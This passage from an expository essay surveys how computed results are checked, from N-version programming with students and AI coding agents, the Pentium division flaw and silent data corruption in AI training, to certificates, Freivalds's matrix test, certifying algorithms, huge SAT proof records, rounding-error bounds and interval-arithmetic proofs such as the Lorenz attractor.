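Even so, comparing outputs can be useful where a vote would not be, because designers who have a safe fallback need to know only that one of the programs is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

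Voting did make failures rarer, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their reply, they give an average failure rate of about 4 in 100,000 for three versions voting together, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for one version. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given a combined rate of about one in a million, so someone who relied on independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about forty.

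*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 23 models, working in three programming languages, produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

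The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

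Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. These programs were more reliable on average than the students' programs, but they gained less from voting. A simple explanation that fits the published figures is that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, the wrong answer would have won the vote in any group of three that included at least two of these 18 programs.

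All these programs were written from one specification, which may itself cause shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity about angles, although Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused the faults they described. Shape of Code reports no published study of how much the shared specification contributes to such mistakes.

Knight and Leveson cite a target for critical aircraft systems of no more than one failure in a billion hours. A single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability, and that other arguments are not strong enough to let engineers take independence for granted.

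### The Pentium that could not divide

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, used several personal computers to count prime numbers and add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) explains that he expected mistakes, so his program also recalculated some quantities that others had published. The program calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit, the circuit that handles decimals, and once to many more places with whole-number arithmetic.

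On 13 June 1994 he noticed that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of code and found a real fault in his compiler, which he took to be the cause. He rewrote the program and started again. On 4 October he found that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor and one with an older 486 gave different sums.

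The two methods on the Pentium had also given different sums, but the difference was smaller than the rounding error he expected. The whole-number method used the floating-point unit for a few steps, so the fault had affected both methods.

He traced the disagreement to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, by repeatedly halving the range of numbers. He then changed one thing at a time. The error persisted on a Pentium with a different motherboard, in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. It disappeared when he switched off the floating-point unit, and it didn't occur on a 486 with the same type of internal connections as the Pentium. After a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, gave the same wrong result, he was certain the chip was at fault.

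The Pentium's designers had accidentally left five cells blank in a table that the chip used for division. In the worst known case, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 when it should have been 1.33382. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion went wrong. Repeating one of those divisions would not have revealed the error, because every Pentium with the flaw gave the same wrong answer every time. Nicely needed a processor of a different design to reveal it. He later recommended doing critical calculations in two entirely different ways, though he thought a wrong result was at least a thousand times more likely to come from software than from this flaw.

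### Chips that fail without warning

The Pentium's fault was in its design. In a large data centre, individual chips can also be defective when they leave the factory, or become defective later, and occasionally give a wrong result without any error signal. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. It received wide attention in 2021, when Meta and Google each reported finding it in their data centres.

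Meta found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a consistent rate for Meta of about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a job spread over 10,000 machines would include about ten defective ones unless someone had removed them. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) found that at least ten times as many defective chips get past factory tests and into data centres as the industry's published targets allow.

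The problem is serious for companies that train large AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, in a long series of steps that each build on the one before, and a wrong value from one chip can spread to all the others. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its Gemini models, says the company expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Google's engineers could repeat a computation exactly, which helped them find the faulty hardware.

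In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from a fault. In one test, the worst machine got nearly 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while three others made no errors. Errors tended to come in bursts, so a short test could easily miss them. Some of the faulty machines had been healthy when they began training work.

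The errors distorted the correction calculated at each training step by at most about 5 per cent. Over many steps, however, the parameters of models trained on faulty machines drifted away from those of models trained on healthy ones, although their scores during initial training stayed similar. When Ma and colleagues trained existing models further on faulty machines, some models had sudden jumps in error, which in some cases ruined the model.

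This kind of exact comparison is very sensitive, but it works only if both machines perform the same operations in the same order, so any mistake in the program affects both. Using two different methods avoids that problem, but the methods round differently, so the comparison has to allow a margin. An error smaller than that margin can go unnoticed, as one did in Nicely's sums.

Checking for impossible values takes much less computation than running everything twice, but it catches very few errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre chip and found that only about 1 per cent of the silent errors produced an infinity or a result that was not a number.

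Running every calculation twice doubles the computing. Volunteers searching for Mersenne primes, which are primes that are one less than a power of two, long accepted the extra computing. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a system that limits the further work needed after an error. It runs a computation twice and, only if the final results differ, traces the difference back and redoes the parts that the error may have affected.

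Training an AI model even once is very expensive, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose repeating only the latest step, and only when an update to the model looks suspicious. This worked well in their experiments on fairly small models. But according to *TrainSDC* (2026), the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful, since some large ones fade while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Repeating only suspicious steps will miss a harmful error that looks ordinary when it happens.

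## Answers that are easier to check than to find

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society that ended with this result:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The number on the left has 21 digits, and the French friar Marin Mersenne claimed in 1644 that it was prime. The mathematician E. T. Bell later wrote that Cole worked out both sides on the blackboard in silence and sat down to applause. Bell also wrote that Cole once said the work had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, distrusts the story, partly because Cole's published paper explains his method in some detail. Corry knows of no other source for the remark about Sundays.

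The search was laborious. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, first checked all the numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. He then looked for two squares whose difference was the number he wanted to factor, because x² − y² equals (x − y) × (x + y). He worked out which remainders x could leave when divided by various small numbers, and eventually found x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Their difference and their sum are the two factors.

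Checking the result takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, perhaps half an hour's work on paper. Édouard Lucas had already announced that his calculations indicated the number was not prime, but his method gave no factors, so anyone who doubted him had to repeat them.

The larger a number is, the wider the gap between the work of finding its factors and the work of checking them. Corry describes how a team led by Samuel Wagstaff split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits in 1997, using about 100,000 hours of computer time. Checking the result by multiplying the factors takes about 7,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand and a computer does in an instant.

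### Certificates and the class NP

Cole's two factors are a certificate, like the clerk's 83 and 97. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Under the exact definition in *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the length of the certificate and the time to check it may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

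For example, take a list of 50 whole numbers and ask whether some of them add up to exactly 1,000,000. If some do, those numbers are the certificate, and you can check it by adding them up. Finding them may be much harder, since there are more than a thousand trillion ways to choose from 50 numbers.

The questions that a program can answer quickly without help form a class called P. Most experts believe from long experience that P is smaller than NP, and so that finding a certificate can be harder than checking one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* points out that nobody has proved that any of the NP problems that look hard really is hard. If P and NP were the same, a fast method would exist for finding every such certificate.

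A "no" is often harder to certify than a "yes", because one example shows that something exists, while showing that it doesn't exist means ruling out every candidate. If no selection from the 50 numbers adds up to 1,000,000, there is no obvious short list of facts that proves it. Cook explains that experts think "no" answers to the hardest questions in NP have no short certificates in general.

Some questions are exceptions, including whether a number is prime. The clerk's other number, 8,053, is prime, so it has no factors to display, but it has a certificate made up of the number 2 and the factorisation 8,052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker looks at the remainders that powers of 2 leave on division by 8,053. The 8,052nd power leaves 1, so the remainders repeat in a cycle whose length divides 8,052. Dividing 8,052 by each of its prime factors gives 4,026, 2,684, 732 and 132. If the cycle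 were shorter than 8,052, its length would divide at least one of these numbers, and that power of 2 would also leave 1. But the four powers leave 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. The cycle therefore includes every number from 1 to 8,052. Since 2 has no factor in common with 8,053, neither does any remainder in the cycle, so no number between 1 and 8,053 divides 8,053.

Repeated squaring gives each of these powers in at most a couple of dozen steps. For a number this small, trial division by every prime up to 89 is no slower. For a prime of a hundred digits, trial division would take far too long, but a certificate of this kind is still quick to check. The checker must also confirm that the factors in the certificate are prime, and large factors need further certificates of the same kind. Finding a certificate can be hard because it requires factoring the number one less than the prime.

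Cook gives a related exception, the question of whether a number has a divisor other than 1 below some limit. Such a divisor proves that the answer is "yes", and the complete list of prime factors proves that it is "no", since anyone can see that none of them is below the limit.

### A random test for a matrix product

Some answers need no certificate because they are easy to test directly. A well-known example is the test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking whether the product of two matrices is correct.

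A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method pairs every row of A with every column of B. For each pair, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products to get one entry of the result. The result has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications in all, or a billion when n = 1,000.

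Suppose a machine claims that the product is C. Freivalds's test works like this:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives a list of n numbers, A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives another list, Cr.
4. If the lists differ anywhere, reject C. If they match, start again with new coin tosses, and accept C after enough matches.

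If C is right, the lists match whatever r is, so the test never rejects a correct product. A small example shows how it catches a wrong one. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine prints 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
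| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

Half of the lists of coin tosses expose the error here, and at least half always do, however large the matrices and wherever the errors are. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Suppose every coin toss is fixed except the one for position j. In the row that contains d, the other columns contribute some total s to the difference between the two computed lists. If the remaining toss gives 0, the lists differ in that row by s, and if it gives 1, they differ by s + d. Since d is not zero, s and s + d cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

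A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and all 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which for n = 1,000 takes at most three million multiplications and about as many additions. Twenty trials take at most 60 million multiplications, while recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion, and the saving grows with n. Faster methods exist, but no known method multiplies matrices with as little computation as this test uses to check the product.

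The twenty trials are independent because the checker tosses the coins afresh for each one. N-version programming, by contrast, had to assume that programmers would make different mistakes, and the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs turned out not to be independent. It doesn't matter whether the wrong entry came from a faulty chip, a bug or deliberate fraud, provided that the checker tosses the coins after the machine has produced its final C. Someone who knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could change the second column of C in any way and pass every time.

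The test as described also needs exact arithmetic. When a computer rounds its results, A(Br) and Cr will rarely match to the last digit even if C is accurate, so the checker has to allow a margin of error, as it does when checking a solution to a set of linear equations by substitution.

### Programs that justify their answers

In the early 1990s Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher were developing LEDA, a library of ready-made programs for problems about graphs and geometry. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. One program decided whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program used a method that mathematicians had proved correct.

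In 1993, according to *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a researcher sent in a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. The program had been in the library since 1991, and *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, says it was used intensively in the years before the discovery.

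For planar graphs, the program already produced a drawing or its equivalent, which a user could inspect. For other graphs, it printed only "no", without evidence. The bug was in these "no" answers, which people believed partly because they knew the method was sound.

Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that the user can easily check. A *certifying algorithm* does this by giving a certificate with every answer. The simplest example in McConnell and colleagues' paper tests whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the certificate is the colouring, and if not, it is an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. An odd cycle rules out such a colouring because colours must alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point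 would need both colours.

To find one or the other, the program colours the points and then checks the lines. For example, if five points, A to E, are joined in a ring, it colours A red, then A's neighbours B and E green, then their neighbours C and D red, noting which point it reached each one from. It then checks every line and finds that C and D are joined but both red. It traces its steps back from C through B to A, and from D through E to A. These paths and the line from C to D form the odd cycle A–B–C–D–E–A.

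A theorem guarantees that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, but the user doesn't need it. He only has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. McConnell and colleagues stress this point, and ask that the reason a certificate proves the answer be as simple as the checking program. This also gives the user a more sensible job than the sceptic does, because he has to follow one short argument only once, and a program can then apply it to every answer.

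Non-planar graphs have certificates too. A theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski published in 1930 implies that every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. One pattern is five points that are all joined to each other. The other is two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. Again, the user only needs the easy direction, which is that a graph containing either pattern can't be drawn without crossings. For the first pattern, this follows from Euler's formula. If a graph is in one piece and drawn without crossings, the number of points plus the number of regions, counting the outside, equals the number of lines plus two. Five points and ten lines would therefore make seven regions. But each region has at least three lines around it and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines can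 form at most six regions.

Mehlhorn and Näher first found these patterns by deleting lines one at a time and restoring any whose removal made the graph planar. This method was simple but much slower on large graphs than the plain yes-or-no test, and they needed some time to find one as fast as the test. Producing a certificate can therefore take extra work, but McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and for many common problems checking takes almost no time compared with the calculation.

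A certificate can also depend on an assumption about the input. If a program reports that a name is not in a telephone directory, it can show two neighbouring entries that the name would have to fall between. A person can check these entries in seconds, but they prove that the name is absent only if the directory is in alphabetical order, and confirming that would mean reading the whole book.

### Checking a program by asking it more questions

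*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) addresses a harder case, in which the program gives only an answer. Its checkers may run the program again on other inputs that they choose, and they may use randomness.

One example is the question of whether two graphs, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose a program answers that they are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names in a copy of the chosen graph, and runs the program to test whether the copy is the same graph as G. A correct program will answer yes for every copy of G and no for every copy of H. But if G and H are really the same, their shuffled copies are indistinguishable, so the program's answer has only a one in two chance of matching the coin toss. A wrong answer of "different" therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing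 all 20 rounds if the test is repeated 20 times. The check works even though nobody knows a short certificate for "different" in general. This back-and-forth between checker and program is the idea behind interactive proofs.

If the program instead reports that G and H are the same, the checker runs it on altered versions of the graphs to work out which point of G corresponds to which point of H. The checker can then test that matching directly, line by line.

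McConnell and colleagues set out the guarantee in two parts. If the program is right on every input, the checker very probably accepts its answer. If the answer under test is wrong, the checker very probably rejects it. The guarantee does not cover a right answer from a program that fails on other inputs. The checker may reject that answer, but the rejection still reveals a real bug in the program. An accepted answer is very probably correct, but the program may still fail on other inputs.

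Related work by Blum and others used random inputs to correct errors as well as detect them. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but gets a few wrong. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number r, have the program add r to x and −r to y, and then have it add the two results. The answer should be the same, but the program has worked on different numbers. A similar method might have helped owners of the flawed Pentium, because multiplying both numbers by the same random factor before dividing would nearly always have produced a pair that the chip divided correctly.

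McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow a checker to be complicated and still assume that it works. The objection seems fair, because a complicated checker adds a lot to what must be trusted. But if a program gives no certificates and nobody can change it, a checker of Blum and Kannan's kind may be the only option.

### The record of a failed search

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars for determining whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

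A computer can check the colouring for 7,824 in a second. For 7,825, the claim is that every possible colouring fails, and the number of possible colourings has more than 2,300 digits. Heule and colleagues did not think that a program's bare report of failure was enough for a theorem, so they had the program record why it failed.

How such a record works is easier to see in a tiny case. Suppose that three numbers P, Q and R have to obey four rules:

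- P is red or Q is red.
- P is red or Q is blue.
- P is blue or R is red.
- P is blue or R is blue.

A record showing that no colouring obeys all four rules needs only two lines. The first reads "P is red". This must be true because if P were blue, the first rule would make Q red and the second would make it blue. The second line reads "contradiction", which follows because P is red and the last two rules then make R both red and blue. For each line, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences until two of them conflict, without ever having to choose or search.

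The real record is in a format called DRAT, which also allows some steps that do not follow from the rules but cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. For example, the two colours are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could fix 2,520 as red. They then split the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, using about 35,000 hours of processor time in total.

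The resulting record was almost 200 terabytes long. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues checked the proofs for all million cases by machine, which took about 16,000 hours of processor time. They also needed a proof that the million cases covered every possibility, because omitting a single case can change the answer. In the problem for 7,824, only one of the million cases had a solution, so a program that skipped it would have wrongly reported that no colouring existed.

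Even compressed, the record took up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently, so Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate that describes how they divided up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full record in about 13,000 hours and then check it in another 16,000. Checking the result this way takes an outsider 29,000 hours in total, not much less than the 35,000 it took to solve the problem originally.

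Checking the record means that a reader does not have to trust the search, which relied on elaborate programs with settings that Heule and colleagues had tuned by hand. The reader still has to trust the hardware, the checking program, and the program that translated the question into rules. The translation program was 19 lines long, short enough for a person to check. It needs checking because, if it had included a false triple, the record might have been a valid proof about a different question.

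Later searches have produced even longer records. *Schur Number Five* (2018), by Heule, showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no two numbers and their sum all have the same colour, even if the two numbers are equal, but that this is impossible for 1 to 161. The record was about two petabytes long, ten times the size of the earlier one, and was accepted by a checker whose own correctness had a machine-checked proof. In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher used the same kind of search to show that any 30 points in a plane, no three of them in line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. A team that included Heule then used a proof assistant to check the translation from geometry into rules, a step that in 2016 had depended on someone reading 19 lines.

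### Where no short certificate is known

Heule and colleagues could not say whether their theorem has a proof a person could read, or whether a proof split into an enormous number of cases is the best there is. More generally, Cook explains that if experts are right about "no" answers, then in any system of logical proof, some true statements of a simple logical kind have no short proofs. Better programming would not get round this, because the short proofs would not exist.

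Everyday planning problems have the same difficulty. A delivery company can easily check that a proposed route visits every customer and is 480 kilometres long. But the route is no evidence that a shorter one doesn't exist, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove this in every case. The company may not need proof, since a good route is useful even if it isn't the best. A mathematician who wants to know the true minimum may have to accept a record as long as the search that produced it.

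A certificate also requires an exact specification of what counts as a correct answer. Mathematicians can say what would prove that a number is prime because "prime" has an exact definition, but "a fair summary of the report" has none, so the best check available is usually a grader that is right most of the time.

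## Bounding the rounding error

Computers usually keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. A machine that keeps three decimals stores 1/3 as 0.333, and multiplying that by 3 gives 0.999. The machine is working correctly, so a rerun will give 0.999 again. Because of such rounding errors, Nicely's comparison of two sums and the test of a matrix product both needed a margin. Choosing a sensible margin requires working out how large the rounding error could be. This is harder in a long calculation, where each step starts from the rounded results of earlier ones and may magnify their errors.

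### The fear of exponential growth

The usual way to solve a set of linear equations is elimination. The solver uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from the other equations, then the second to remove the second unknown from those that remain, and so on until the last equation has a single unknown. The solver finds that unknown, then works backwards to find the rest.

In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling argued that solving n equations by elimination requires about 0.6n extra digits (n × log₁₀ 4), because each further equation might make the error four times as large. Bueler (2013), in *Review of Turing (1948)*, points out that a thousand equations would then need 600-digit arithmetic. An error bound that is too cautious, as this one was, can waste a lot of work. Turing explained in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948) that elimination fell into disrepute and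 people looked for methods of successive approximation that were considerably more laborious.

The mathematician Leslie Fox used elimination on practical problems and found no such growth. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine (1947) analysed the errors for positive definite matrices, a symmetric kind common in physics and statistics. Von Neumann told Turing in January 1947 that his conclusions were reassuring, and Turing reached similar ones for general matrices.

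Turing acknowledged that errors could grow exponentially. His example was close to a set of equations in which each unknown has the coefficient 1 in its own equation and −1 in every later one. Suppose there are four equations, and the right-hand side of the first is wrong by one unit in its last digit. To remove the first unknown from the other three, the solver adds the first equation to each, which passes the error on to all of them. He then adds the second equation to the third and fourth, which now have errors of two units each. Adding the third to the fourth gives the fourth an error of four units. With fifty equations, the last one would be wrong by about 280 trillion units.

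This happens because every step adds and none subtracts. In most sets of equations the signs are mixed and the errors partly cancel. Turing showed that if the solver always divides by the largest available coefficient, the relative error in the last number he divides by is at most about

n² × (largest entry in the inverse) × (rounding error per step).

The inverse is the grid of numbers that converts the right-hand sides into the solution. For 100 equations, n² is 10,000, which requires four extra digits, while Hotelling's rule requires sixty. The size of the inverse may require more digits, depending on the equations.

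### Backward error and condition number

James Wilkinson worked with Turing at the National Physical Laboratory in those years, a time he describes in his 1970 Turing Award lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*. In his own analysis of elimination, published in 1961, Wilkinson started from the computed answer and asked which problem it solves exactly. The *backward error* is the smallest change to the original numbers that would make the computed answer exactly right. Wilkinson showed that elimination gives a small backward error unless the numbers grow a great deal during the calculation, which is rare in practice.

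Turing had come close to this idea. In analysing a related method, he noted that most of the final error was equivalent to the effect of a small error in the original matrix. Bueler says that Turing did not use Wilkinson's backward analysis, but Dopico, in *Turing and Gaussian elimination*, quotes a more generous judgement that he "exploited backward error ideas".

A small backward error does not guarantee an accurate answer, because some problems are very sensitive to small changes. The *condition number*, a term Turing introduced, measures this sensitivity. If it is 1,000, a relative change of one part in a million in the original numbers can change the solution by about one part in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the relative error in the answer is at most the relative backward error times the condition number.

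The following two equations are badly ill-conditioned:

0.780x + 0.563y = 0.217
0.913x + 0.659y = 0.254

The solution is x = 1, y = −1. Suppose two programs give different answers, and someone who does not know the solution checks each answer by substituting it into the equations. The *residual* is the difference between the result of the substitution and the right-hand side.

| Answer | First equation gives | Residual | Second equation gives | Residual |
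|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.999, −1.001) | 0.215657 | 0.001343 | 0.252428 | 0.001572 |
| (0.341, −0.087) | 0.216999 | 0.000001 | 0.254000 | 0 |

The first answer is right to within 0.001, and the second is far off. But the second has much smaller residuals, so anyone who judges the answers by their residuals will choose the wrong one.

Going from the true solution to the wrong one lowers x by 0.659 and raises y by 0.913. In the first equation, this lowers the x term by 0.514020 and raises the y term by 0.514019, so the total hardly changes. In the second equation, the two changes cancel exactly. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a point can lie very close to both while being far from where they cross.

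The inverse of this matrix has entries as large as 913,000, so an error of 0.000001 in the right-hand side of the first equation becomes an error of 0.659 in x and 0.913 in y. One of Turing's condition numbers, which averages over random errors in the coefficients, is about 1.1 million for this matrix, so an answer can easily lose six digits of accuracy.

The substitution check is still useful because it shows that the second answer has a tiny backward error, meaning that the answer would be exactly right if 0.217 were 0.216999. The second answer is wrong only if the numbers in the equations are exact. If 0.217 is a measurement rounded to three decimals, the data give no reason to prefer (1, −1), and more accurate arithmetic would not provide one.

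The effect also occurs in systems of more than two equations. A University of Colorado handout, *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system*, gives five equations and an answer that is off by only 0.00001 in each. The third unknown in that answer is about −12.4 instead of 2.52.

Turing thought it difficult to judge the accuracy of a solution without finding the inverse. But he also showed how to check a claimed inverse. The checker multiplies the original matrix by it, and the product should have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Let q be the largest discrepancy times the number of equations. If q is less than 1, it follows from Turing's argument that no entry of the claimed inverse is wrong by more than

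q/(1 − q)

times its largest entry. For two equations and a largest discrepancy of 0.001, that is about 0.2 per cent. Unlike Cole's multiplication, this check is not cheap. It takes n³ multiplications, about three times as many as solving the equations once. The check also involves rounding, so the checker needs a way to bound the errors in the bound.

### Computing with lower and upper bounds

In *interval arithmetic*, a program stores each number as an interval, with a lower bound and an upper bound that the true value lies between. To add two intervals, it adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. To subtract, it takes the second interval's upper bound from the first's lower bound, and the second's lower bound from the first's upper bound. It always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can never push the true value outside the interval.

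For example, with three decimals, 1/3 lies between 0.333 and 0.334, and 2/7 lies between 0.285 and 0.286. The lower bounds multiply to 0.094905, which the program rounds down to 0.094, and the upper bounds multiply to 0.095524, which it rounds up to 0.096. The true product, 2/21 or 0.0952..., lies between these two results.

The two ill-conditioned equations are a better test. The usual formula for x and y divides by

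0.780 × 0.659 − 0.563 × 0.913.

With five decimals, the first product is exactly 0.51402, and the second lies between 0.51401 and 0.51402. The difference is between 0 and 0.00001, and because it might be 0, the program cannot safely divide by it and has to stop without an answer. With six decimals, the program gets a difference of exactly 0.000001 and finds the answer (1, −1). Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that if the program and the hardware work correctly, the bounds always contain the true value, though they may be too wide to be useful.

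Bounds often become too wide when a variable occurs more than once, because the program treats each occurrence as a separate quantity. Suppose x lies between 1 and 1.1, and a program repeatedly replaces x with x − 0.5x. This halves x, so after one step the true value lies between 0.5 and 0.55. The program gives 0.45 to 0.6, because it subtracts half of 1.1 from 1 for the lower bound and half of 1 from 1.1 for the upper. The gap between the bounds grows by half at every step. After twenty steps the bounds are more than 300 apart, although the true value is about one millionth.

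Writing 0.5x instead of x − 0.5x solves the problem here. A complicated formula may have no such simplification, but the program can divide the range into smaller pieces. For x between 0 and 1, the largest value of x(1 − x) is 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. With ten equal pieces the bound falls to 0.30, and with a hundred it falls to 0.255. Using more pieces takes more computing time, which rises steeply when several variables each need dividing.

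### The Lorenz attractor

Mathematicians have used intervals to prove theorems, including Thomas Hales's theorem on the densest packing of spheres. Another well-known example concerns three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere:

x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = 28x − y − xz
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes over time, and likewise for y and z. When a computer follows a point moving by these rules, the path traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, called the Lorenz attractor. Paths that start very close together soon separate.

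Rounding errors grow in the same way, so the simulated path eventually departs from the true path with the same starting point. The pictures therefore did not rule out the true paths eventually settling into a very long loop. In 1998 Stephen Smale put the question on a list of important problems for the next century. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, gave the full proof that the attractor exists and behaves chaotically.

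Warwick Tucker avoided following any path for long by tracking each one only from one downward crossing of the horizontal plane z = 27 to the next. He divided a region of this plane into small rectangles. His program carried each rectangle forward in short stages, and at each stage computed a new rectangle containing every place its points could have reached, including the effects of rounding errors. If a rectangle grew too large, the program split it and followed the pieces separately.

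The interval calculations showed that every path that returns to the plane lands inside the region again. This proves that paths stay near some attracting set, but as Tucker's slides for *The Lorenz attractor exists* (2013) point out, that set could still be a single stable loop. To rule this out, the program also tracked pairs of neighbouring points. It gave each rectangle a narrow range of directions and showed that two points separated in one of those directions are still separated in an allowed direction when they return. It also bounded how much the distance between them grows. The distance need not grow on every circuit, but over many circuits it grows enough to exclude a stable loop.

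All of these conditions are inequalities, which suits the method. An interval can prove that a number is less than 2, but it can almost never prove that a number is exactly 2 if the calculation involves any rounding.

The program could not follow every path to its end, because some approach the point (0, 0, 0) ever more slowly and never arrive, so following them would take infinitely many steps. Whenever a rectangle entered a small cube around that point, Tucker stopped the computation, worked out by mathematical analysis where its paths could leave the cube, and restarted from there. More than half of his thesis deals with this cube.

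Rounding outward protects a proof from rounding errors, but a mistake in the program can still produce bounds for the wrong quantity. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, reports that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his own programs. On the web page for *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker acknowledges that code of this size is hard to verify, and offers a smaller program as a sanity check. It follows many points from each rectangle by a standard method and compares the results with his bounds. This could expose a gross mistake, but it cannot prove that the bounds hold for the points it does not follow.

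Fabian Immler went much further by writing a new program and proving it correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). His program used affine arithmetic, a refinement of intervals that tracks uncertainties from the same source and so reduces the problem with repeated variables. It confirmed Tucker's numerical bounds in about 132 hours of processor time, while Tucker's own program took about 30 hours on a different machine. Immler had to assume Tucker's analysis of the small cube, and he did not formalise the final steps from the bounds to the theorem. His work therefore confirms the part of the proof where rounding was a danger, but people still have to check the rest.

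### A recent result on fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions of a certain kind, which may not be smooth. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) claims a computer-assisted proof that the same starting state can lead to more than one such solution, even with no outside force. Whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time is a separate question, which OpenAI claimed in 2026 to have settled.

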